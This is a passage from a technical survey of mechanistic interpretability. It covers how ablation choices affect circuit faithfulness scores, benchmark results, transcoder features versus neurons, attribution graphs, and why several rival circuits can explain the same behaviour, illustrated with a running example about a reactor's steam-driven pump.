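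Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, rescored several circuits with three kinds of replacement value. The third is a constant trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. In the docstring task, the model supplies the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Mean | Resampled | Learned constant |
|---|---|---|---|
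| IOI, found by hand (26 heads) | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| IOI, found by exact patching (402 edges) | 1.17 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| IOI, found by a trained mask (about 260 edges) | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Docstring, found by hand (8 heads) | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Docstring, found by gradients (500 edges) | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The same circuit can score very differently depending on the ablation method. The hand-made IOI circuit looks almost perfect under mean ablation but loses a third of the behaviour under resampling. The trained mask looks badly off under mean ablation but is perfect under resampling.

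### What each replacement value deletes

Each value removes different information, so the tests measure different things and no single value is the correct one.

Suppose a part of the model has a value of 5 on the high-pressure sentence and 1 on the low-pressure one, and each unit of that value adds one point to the lead of "steam". The part's mean value over the two sentences is 3.

| Replacement | New value | Fall in *m* |
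|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 3 | 2 |
| Resampled from the low-pressure sentence | 1 | 4 |

Setting the part to zero removes everything it contributes, including what it adds to every sentence about a pump. Replacing it with its mean across the sentences keeps what they have in common and removes only what is specific to this one. Resampling also keeps what the two sentences share, but it adds the information that the pump is low-pressure, which favours "electricity".

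This last effect was clear in a task where Pythia 2.8B had to name a famous athlete's sport. With three possible sports, ablating the whole model with mean values gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the inserted values always came from an athlete in a different sport. The circuit on its own also scored 0% with resampling. Miller and colleagues point out that its discoverers were looking for where the model recalls the sport and hadn't claimed to find a full circuit.

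The choice matters even when the correct algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a short program that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries only the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling leaves them intact and the edge looks unnecessary. Zeroing the edge destroys the positions, so the edge looks necessary. Three search methods had seemed to fail on this model because they used resampling, while the answer key was based on zeroing. With a matching answer key, and with two of the methods adjusted to work on edges, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

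For domain knowledge, a researcher has to decide whether the circuit should include the parts that represent the subject. Resampling between two pump sentences leaves them out because both sentences share the subject. Zeroing would add them to the circuit, along with everything the model needs to write English. To include the parts for the reactor topic but not those for English, the researcher could replace activations with their mean over text on many subjects, which would delete the topic and keep what all the texts share.

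### Right answers and wrong ones

An average score can also hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared each circuit's choice with the full model's on every prompt, separating prompts the model got right from those it got wrong. With mean ablation, four IOI circuits matched 97.3–99.5% of the model's right choices but only 11.4–41.7% of its wrong ones.

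The hand-made circuit has a faithfulness of 0.96, but it matched only 15.2% of GPT-2 Small's errors. The task offers only two names, so the circuit picked the right one in the other 84.8% of these cases. It does the task better than the model it is meant to explain. GPT-2 Small makes so few mistakes on these sentences (225 in one test set of 26,000) that they hardly affect the average.

Zhang and colleagues added back 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position, which raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original search had therefore left out identifiable parts of the model that cause many of its mistakes.

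On school science questions, the gap is smaller and harder to interpret. A circuit with 1% of the edges in Google's Gemma 2 2B matched 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the errors. But models tend to make errors on close calls, where a small disturbance can change the choice. A circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama 3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the right answers and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the errors. Close calls explain the whole gap for that circuit, but not for IOI, where a gap remained in every circuit after the same adjustment.

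A safety inspector mostly wants to know why a model would give a wrong answer, so a circuit for reactor questions should also be tested on questions the model gets wrong. The test needs many of these, and they are easier to collect from hard reactor questions than from prompts about names in a shop.

### The current benchmark results

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) removes some of this freedom by fixing the prompts, the altered inputs and the measure for everyone. It has four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy and a hard part. Researchers submit rankings or circuits for up to four models, and the benchmark tests them on private data, which for IOI includes names that don't appear in the public data.

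The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line where faithfulness equals 1, so 0 is best.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results from a competition on the benchmark. The best distances on the private data were:

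| Task | Model | Random edges | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Colour questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Science, easy | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Science, hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 |

Several of these are gradient methods that Mueller and colleagues had already tested. One of the competition's improvements was to recompute the scores on resampled training data and drop edges that helped in some samples and hurt in others.

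Results from late 2026 look far more dramatic when measured by CPR. Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported in September that their method led the public leaderboard with an average of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But a set of circuits that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits give the right answer a much larger lead than the full model does. This can happen because the model also contains parts that favour the wrong answer, and a search that selects for a larger lead leaves them out. In the earlier example, a pump circuit that kept only parts favouring "steam" and reached a logit difference of 11 would have a faithfulness of (11 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 3.

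Such a circuit may be useful for finding what helps the model, but it's a poor description of what the model does. Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and another, that circuits with more than half of the edges account for half of the area. A random ranking scores about 0.25 only because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows into the whole model. When Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues ran their own method on the public test data, it beat the leader's published circuits on CMD, damage and net score.

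*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding parts that work against the right answer. Small circuits made up of the strongest parts may contain many of these and so have low faithfulness. The objection has some merit for small circuits, but a description of the whole model must eventually include these parts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for extracting circuits, reports several measures separately because they may not agree.

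Matching the output also doesn't guarantee that the edges are right. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a known IOI circuit so they could check the edge rankings against it. The best method scored a true edge above a false one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exact edge patching, which had the lowest distance on GPT-2 Small, did so only 28% of the time. The researchers used fewer examples for this slow method, which may partly explain the result, and it also tests edges one at a time.

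### Beyond templated sentences

A small distance on the benchmark's science questions is weak evidence that anyone has located scientific knowledge, even though these questions look like the best available evidence about circuits for domain knowledge. Their altered inputs change the labels of the options, such as A to D, or their order, but leave the science the same. Wu and Barez argue that changing the labels mostly finds edges that match an answer to its label, not edges that recall facts or connect the question to the options.

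Wu and Barez instead kept the options and replaced the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" If the options were steam, electricity, diesel and compressed air, the circuit would have to contain whatever connects the question about the HPCI pump to "steam". They tested Llama 3.2 1B on the hard ARC questions and on nine subjects from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that includes professional medicine. They looked for a separate circuit for each question because two questions about medicine may need different facts.

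The usual faithfulness score broke down on single questions. For one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04 and the altered question −0.16 (here as a difference in probability), which makes the denominator only 0.12. A circuit that scored 0.10 got a faithfulness of about 2.15. Another circuit got −1.57. Wu and Barez replaced the score with

1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − altered question|, 1)

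which stays between 0 and 1 and treats a circuit that is too good like one that is too bad.

The standard gradient method needed about 200,000 edges to reach an average of 0.6 on MMLU, which is 51.7% of the model and barely counts as a circuit. A second method extracted a circuit from each question and from each of nine paraphrases of it, then kept whichever of the ten circuits scored best on the original question. This method reached 0.6 with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the model, and also beat the standard method on ARC.

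The gain is large, but the researchers chose each circuit by its score on the same question they used to report the result, so they skipped the held-out test that should end the procedure. Luck alone doesn't explain the result, because on astronomy questions the best of ten random circuits scored near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges. On the IOI task, circuits from different versions of a sentence also shared some edges. A fairer test would choose the circuit on one set of paraphrases and score it on others.

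The completeness check is less convincing. Removing a circuit left the model with a low score, as it should, but this happened with every method, even those whose circuits had failed to reproduce the answer, so the check doesn't distinguish good circuits from bad ones. An average of 0.6 also leaves a sizeable gap between the circuit and the model.

In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) studied questions that come with a passage of text. They took 1,000 factual questions, had a model write a passage for each, and changed the answer in the passage. If the passage places Seattle's Space Needle in New York, a model that answers "New York" must be using the passage. In a second version, they replaced the answer with a punctuation mark, so that the model had to rely on memory.

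The score for a set of components is 1 minus the probability of the model's original answer after those components are patched. It measures the damage from patching, so a score of 0.95 means the original answer has a 5% chance left. When the models answered from the passage, patching about 10 attention heads scored above 0.95. Answers from memory took more than 30 heads to reach a fairly high score, and MLP blocks mattered more for them. The components behind the two kinds of answer overlapped little.

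The heads for using a passage also mattered on three public question sets that were not used to find them. Removing the heads' direct connections to the output reduced accuracy more than removing a random circuit did. The researchers could also make the model answer from the passage instead of from memory. Strengthening attention to the answer in the passage did this for 92% of the questions that the model had answered from memory, and ablating the main MLP blocks for memory did it for 68%.

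The circuit behind a reactor assistant's answer therefore depends heavily on whether the manual is in the prompt. If it is, a small and fairly stable set of heads may account for much of the answer, but those heads copy text whatever its subject. Recalling knowledge stored in the model's weights seems to involve more components. Basu and colleagues also concentrated on components that act directly on the output at the last token, so their circuits explain little about how the models select which fact to recall.

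### Writing pairs for expert answers

All of these experiments score a short answer, usually one token. Wu and Barez note that no existing circuit method fully handles longer answers, because each new word depends on the words before it. An engineer is more likely to ask a question that needs a longer answer, such as "What should the operators do about the HPCI pump in a long station blackout?" A good answer could start with the batteries, the water level or the steam supply. Two correct answers may share few words, and there is no single wrong word whose logit can be subtracted to compute the logit difference.

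Altering the question is just as hard. Mueller and colleagues point out that the altered input largely defines the task. Replacing HPCI with the low-pressure pump changes the power source, operating pressure, and availability, so the circuit would mix three pieces of knowledge. Lengthening the blackout from two hours to twelve isolates the effect of the batteries, but only an expert can say whether that changes the right action at a given plant. The model also has to answer both versions correctly, or the circuit will reflect something other than the knowledge.

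Patching usually copies a value from one position to the same position in the other sentence, so both sentences need the same number of tokens in the same order. Basu and colleagues could use passages of different lengths because they patched only the last position.

Arora and colleagues show that neurons can be scored without pairs of inputs. They compared each neuron's value with zero instead of its value on a second input, and still found small circuits for verb agreement. But they tested those circuits using the difference between the right verb and the wrong one, so they needed to know both answers. For questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they scored neurons by their effect on the sum of the five highest logits. This measure requires no wrong answer, but it also picks up neurons that only make the output grammatical or indicate that a city comes next.

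As a workable compromise, experts could mark the decisive words in a written answer. For example, the experimenter could fix the text up to "Once the batteries are exhausted, the pump's controls will" and compare "fail" with "work". The paired version would say that the batteries are charged. A long answer might contain ten such points, each with its own pairs and its own circuit. This would test what the model writes at each point, but not why it includes that point. In Lee's experiment, the silenced model mostly left details out and rarely got them wrong, so a test with fixed text could miss the main effect.

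## Neurons, learned features and replacement models as units of a circuit

A circuit with a high score can still explain very little. Suppose a search for the reactor-pump circuit returns 200 numbered neurons and the connections between them. An engineer can check that these neurons produce "steam", but can't predict how the model will answer a new question without knowing what each neuron responds to and contributes.

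A wrong label can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose an analyst labels the neuron from the earlier example "high-pressure systems", when it only detects the word "high". The analyst would then predict that the neuron activates on "HPCI" and not on "high water level". Both predictions are wrong, and so is any explanation that relies on them.

A circuit's parts are easier or harder to label depending on which units the researcher chooses. For several years, most researchers believed that single neurons were too muddled to label, so they trained a second network to describe the language model in more readable units. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that this second network is often unnecessary.

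### Why researchers turned away from neurons

An easily readable neuron for the word "blue", as Barez and colleagues describe it, would have a large activation on "blue" and an activation close to zero otherwise. Changing its activation would push the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many neurons seem to activate on other things too. For example, one neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text (Anthropic, 2023). A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic.

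The usual explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation about neurons and that superposition is only one possible cause of it.

Two coordinates can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along its own direction gives 1, and a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5. A nonlinear function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this interference. If two features are active at once, each measures only 0.5, so the scheme works best for features that rarely occur together. A single coordinate responds to several features, which may have nothing in common.

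Superposition would also make circuits hard to read. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* notes that a polysemantic neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. The weight between two such neurons therefore has no single meaning.

### Learned features and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder describes a vector of activations *x* as the sum of a few features from a large set:

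*f* = *g*(W_enc(*x* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc)

*x* = W_dec *f* + *b*_pre + ε

In the first equation, *f* holds one activation per feature, and the nonlinear function *g* sets most of them to zero. In the second, W_dec holds a direction for each feature. The reconstruction is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation. The *b* terms are learned constants, and ε is the reconstruction error. Training reduces this error while keeping few features active.

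In the earlier toy example, an MLP block's output on the pump sentence was (4, 5), and its contribution to the score for "steam" was the sum of the two numbers, 9. Suppose the only active feature has the direction (1, 1) and an activation of 4, and the constants are zero. The reconstruction is then (4, 4) and the error is (0, 1). The error makes up only 2.4% of the output's squared length but contributes 1 of the 9 points for "steam", or 11%. So a reconstruction can capture nearly all of an output's squared length and still miss a larger share of its contribution to the answer's score.

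A transcoder uses the same kind of equations to predict an MLP block's output from its input. It is a replacement model because it can stand in for the block, whereas an autoencoder describes the activations at one place without explaining the block's computation. To find how strongly one feature directly affects a later one, a researcher multiplies the earlier feature's activation by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature detects. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to all later layers, so the description doesn't have to repeat a feature at every layer it passes through.

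Arora and colleagues mention faults in learned features, including splitting, where one concept breaks up into several features, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for "emergency pumps" might not activate on the HPCI pump because another feature covers that pump alone. An analyst who relied on the general feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat the HPCI pump as an emergency pump.

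The features also depend on the training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*) trained transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, then repeated the training with a different random seed. About 9,800 features had a close match in the other run when the transcoder had 32,000 features, and only 22,000 did when it had a million. If a circuit is built from features that don't reappear after retraining, it may describe the transcoder more than the model.

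### A diagnosis traced through features

The best-known medical example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to draw attribution graphs. Each graph shows, for one prompt, how active features influenced one another and the next word.

The prompt described a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. These findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that can affect vision, though the prompt didn't name it. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it sensibly chose visual disturbances.

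The graph shows roughly these steps:

1. Features for pregnancy, abdominal pain, headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests become active.
2. Together they activate features for preeclampsia. Some of them also activate features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders.
3. The preeclampsia features activate features for two further signs of the disorder, problems with vision and protein in the urine.
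4. The vision features raise the probability of "visual disturbances".

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The vision features became much less active, and the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile-duct problem.

The model's new question is stronger evidence than a fall in a test score because it suited the main competing diagnosis. We would expect this if the suppressed features represented preeclampsia and the model was using them to choose its question. General damage would be unlikely to produce such a coherent change. When Lee silenced six units, by contrast, the answers mostly became shorter and vaguer, which many kinds of damage could cause.

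The result still concerns one patient, and it doesn't show that the model would recognise preeclampsia from other symptoms or weigh blood pressure correctly in a borderline case. Lindsey and colleagues also report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Missing from the graph

An attribution graph has to account for the model's actual activations, but the transcoder only approximates them, so the researchers add the error ε to the graph as extra nodes. An error node can influence later features and the answer, but it has no label and no incoming connections. In the toy example, the graph would attribute 8 points of the score for "steam" to a named feature and 1 point to an error node. If that 1 point decided between "steam" and "electricity", the graph couldn't explain the choice.

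The graph also holds attention fixed at the weights each head gave to earlier tokens in the original run. Suppose a head gives the blood-pressure reading a weight of 0.7, and the vector there would add 2 points towards preeclampsia at a weight of 1. The graph correctly shows a contribution of 1.4 points, but it doesn't show why the weight was 0.7.

This gap matters most when a model fails to use relevant information. If the weight were 0.05, the blood pressure reading would contribute only 0.1 points and would probably drop out of the graph. The graph would then not show why the model barely used the reading, which a doctor would want to know.

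Besides attention, Arora and colleagues freeze the number that rescales the residual stream and part of the nonlinear function inside each MLP block. The resulting graph is accurate for small changes around one prompt. A larger change can shift all of the frozen quantities, so researchers have to check the graph's predictions by intervening on the original model, as Lindsey and colleagues did.

### Circuits built from neurons

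Using neurons as the units requires no trained replacement model and introduces no reconstruction error. Neurons looked like poor units in most earlier comparisons, but Arora and colleagues point out that those comparisons often used MLP output coordinates, which need circuits about 100 times larger than MLP neurons do.

When the researchers ranked the parts with integrated gradients, their circuits for subject-verb agreement still needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder features. Ranking with another method, RelP, removed this difference and produced the nearly perfect 200-neuron circuits described earlier. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations when it computes gradients, and needs one backward pass instead of ten. The researchers scored the circuits on the original model, so the approximations affected only which neurons they chose.

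Arora and colleagues then repeated one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies in another model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a two-hop question because the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons with a strong influence on the output. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

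The researchers varied the strength of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group across 50 questions of the same kind. For most of them, they could make the model name the state instead of its capital. This test is useful because it covers many prompts, unlike the graph for one patient.

However, the diagram shows only 23 labelled neurons out of the circuit's 257 (9%), and the researchers chose them partly because their descriptions fit an explanation of the circuit. They had also excluded 12 neurons by hand before drawing any circuits. Some of the labels are imprecise too. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". These neurons may well help answer this question, but their group names don't describe what they do in other contexts.

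Using neurons also avoids the question of whether a transcoder trained on the original Gemma still fits a fine-tuned copy like Lee's. But fine-tuning can change what a neuron responds to, so labels made for the original model may no longer be accurate.

### Automatic labels

Because nobody can label hundreds of neurons by hand for every question, Arora and colleagues used descriptions from an automated method. A language model writes 20 candidate descriptions of a neuron, and a second model predicts the neuron's activations from each one. The method keeps the description that gives the best predictions. *ADAG* (2026), by the same team, automated the rest of the process, including the grouping of neurons.

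Automatic labelling now works well on simple chains. In a 2026 test, it recovered the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 two-hop prompts. However, people already expect to find this step, and a labelling model given a question about Dallas and the answer Austin might produce "Texas" without using any information from the circuit. An experimenter could measure this by giving the model randomly chosen active neurons from the same prompts and counting how often it still produces the right step.

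A label can also miss a neuron's role because it describes only what activates the neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds "John" to the output for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic description doesn't include the name John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, even though its effect on the output is simple and the same in both cases.

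A reactor model could contain a similar neuron that promotes the word "steam" in text about emergency pumps, old locomotives and cooking vegetables. An analyst who labelled the neuron from its inputs might call it incoherent, or might call it a reactor neuron after seeing only the pump examples. Its output shows what it does in the circuit and that it holds no knowledge specific to reactors.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

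Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two kinds of unit in 13 public transcoders. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the direction it detects and the direction it writes both closely match those of one neuron. These features made up a small part of each transcoder but were active much more often than the others. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, the model Lee started from, they made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of the activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%.

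These results suggest that transcoder features often reproduce neurons in the original MLP block. Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that only these neuron features correspond reliably to something in the block, because other features change between training runs. The evidence for this is strong in small transcoders but weaker in large ones. With 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 9,800 that recurred in the second run were neuron features. With a million features, 10,500 of the 22,000 recurring features were neuron features, so more than half had no matching neuron.

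They also tested a model that kept only the most active neurons in an MLP block. It performed poorly without further training. After they trained one linear correction to the block's output, its predictions were closer to the original model's than with transcoders, even though the neurons reconstructed the activations less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions, which is the reverse of the problem in the toy example.

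Transcoders still have an advantage for specific phrases. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. Neuron features are also rare in early layers. These limitations matter for the HPCI pump, whose name is a fixed technical phrase that the model may well recognise in its early layers. Tracing the whole path to "steam" might require learned features for the name and neurons for the later steps.

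### The dispute over readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, argues much more broadly that most neurons in modern models are understandable and that superposition was mostly a misdiagnosis. The main estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

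Cammarata's explanation is that a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would think the neuron mixed unrelated things. Similarly, a famous neuron in an image model responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape.

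The 90% measures something different from the 1.7% of neurons that an earlier project of Cammarata's could interpret in GPT-2 XL, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. The 1.7% counts neurons for which a short automatic explanation captured more than half of the variation in activity, while the 90% counts poles that seem to have one main job. Cammarata has since re-examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Since the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools and a different standard.

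Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata accepts that the number depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, but thinks the exact figure matters little.

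The threshold can matter a great deal for a circuit. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron that responds mainly to the Titanic, but also weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts this as one main function with related secondary ones. But if the neuron were weakly active on the pump question and added a little to the score for "steam", the label "Titanic" would be baffling in the pump circuit, where the secondary response would be the part that matters.

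Other results suggest that both sides are partly right. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily texts that activate one unit can be distinguished from texts that activate others. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the full range of activations. Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tied concepts to particular ranges of a neuron's activation and found that changing only the relevant range did much less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron.

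### Weak activations and model size

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, provides some evidence that weak activations can safely be ignored. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts that the router had chosen raised the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by only 2.9%.

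This average increase could come from large failures on a few tokens. Suppose the original loss is 2 per token, so a 2.9% rise adds 0.058. The average would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the loss on the other rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. If that token were "steam", the weak activations would matter a lot. Testing the reduced model on a few hundred reactor facts would show whether this happens.

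*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply posted by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons on each token (37.9%), and the largest needed about 286,000 (21.5%). The reply also found that the model Tigges and colleagues studied needed 12% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, when the analysis included an expert that is always switched on.

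These numbers are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits for verb agreement, which only have to explain why the model prefers one verb form to another while the other neurons stay at their average values. Predicting ordinary text requires all of the model's abilities at once. But the numbers make reading a whole model neuron by neuron less realistic, because an analyst would have to follow hundreds of thousands of activations for every word.

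Tigges and colleagues also tested their written descriptions of neurons. From a description alone, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text. A passage about emergency pumps is easy to distinguish from a random web page, so a better test of a reactor label would use passages about ordinary feedwater pumps for comparison. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the model uses.

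Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron contributes to the output at a given moment, a narrower question that may be more useful for circuits. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Even a neuron that never does this can contribute unrelated concepts on different prompts, so the result supports interpreting a circuit for one prompt more than giving each neuron a permanent label.

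They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons mostly represent related concepts. They report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that steering a model's behaviour with neurons works about as well as using trained methods. Readable neurons are therefore useful in practice, but a neuron with a fitting description isn't necessarily the best detector of the concept described.

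### From readable neurons to a verified circuit

A circuit can be wrong even if every label in it is accurate. In Arora and colleagues' Texas circuit, for example, the neurons in the "state" group had sensible descriptions and strong attribution scores, and the question plainly involves a state. Yet steering this group didn't change the model's top answer, while steering each of the other five groups did. The group may have a backup, or it may matter less than its score suggests, and we can't tell which from the labels alone.

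Small rates of mislabelling also add up across a circuit. If 90% of its neurons have one main function, as Cammarata estimates for poles in general, then a circuit of 200 neurons contains about 20 that don't. If those exceptions are spread at random, a path through five neurons has only a 59% chance of containing none of them. This is close to Nanda's other worry, reported by Hindustan Times, that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee a complete picture.

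*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) argues that a language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and that several combinations of them can each be enough for a task. In its example, a doctor is deciding whether to trust an unusual diagnosis. For the diagnosis to be trustworthy, the model must contain a sound mechanism for recognising the disease, and that mechanism must be active in this case and control the answer.

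Suppose a language model uses two paths to answer that steam drives the high-pressure coolant injection (HPCI) pump. One recognises the high-pressure system and connects it to steam, while the other adds "steam" whenever a sentence mentions a reactor pump. Both paths consist of readable neurons and support the right answer for the HPCI pump, but the second also pushes towards "steam" for the low-pressure pump, which is wrong. An analyst who found only the first path would have a clear, correctly labelled circuit but no warning of this error.

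To verify the circuit, an experimenter should use its labels to predict what an intervention will do before making it. If one neuron represents the high-pressure system and feeds another that represents steam-driven equipment, then suppressing the first should weaken the second by about the amount the graph predicts and lower the score for "steam" relative to "electricity". If the influence passes through the second neuron, holding that neuron at its normal value while suppressing the first should prevent most of the drop in score. The experimenter should then repeat the test with "HPCI" in place of the full name, and with the low-pressure pump. For replacement models, paraphrase tests and certified bounds can extend these checks beyond a single prompt.

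## Rival explanations and statistical tests

An engineer who found only one of the two routes to "steam" could report excellent scores for it and still be wrong about how the model answers. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle narrow it down to a single value. Similarly, a circuit is identifiable if the chosen tests rule out every incompatible rival. In the cases researchers have been able to check, many rivals usually pass the tests.

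### Eighty-five perfect circuits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate circuit. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran each possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR without error.

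They then tried to read the neurons in each perfect circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had an average of 536 readings that were consistent from input to output, for a total of about 45,500 across all the circuits. A made-up network with three neurons, P, Q and R, shows how one neuron can have two readings. Its output is (2 + P − 4Q − 2R) / 3.

| Inputs that are on | P | Q | R | Output |
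|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

P computes OR if we count it as on at 1 or above, and AND if we count it as on only at 2. Both readings fit the output, because Q and R already tell the three rows apart, but they describe different algorithms. Under the OR reading, P checks that at least one input is on, while under the AND reading it is another detector for both inputs being on.

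In another test, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for computing XOR, then looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when values were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading, and preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one either.

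These counts overstate the problem somewhat, since a circuit with one extra harmless connection counts as a new circuit. Networks that learned several logic gates at once also had fewer rival explanations, at least up to four gates. But in a somewhat bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. A language model learns a vast number of tasks, which may reduce the number of rival explanations, but it is also much larger, which may increase it. Nobody has shown which effect is stronger.

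### When a backup hides the effect

Redundancy often produces rival explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a minimal example, adapted here to the reactor pump. Two routes, A and B, each switch on when the text names the high-pressure pump. The model answers "steam" if either is on, and "electricity" otherwise. The table compares the full model with three circuits, keeping any route outside a circuit off.

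| Test | Full model | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure sentence | Steam | Steam | Steam | Steam |
| Low-pressure sentence | Electricity | Electricity | Electricity | Electricity |
| Low-pressure sentence, A forced on | Steam | Steam | Electricity | Steam |
| Low-pressure sentence, B forced on | Steam | Electricity | Steam | Steam |

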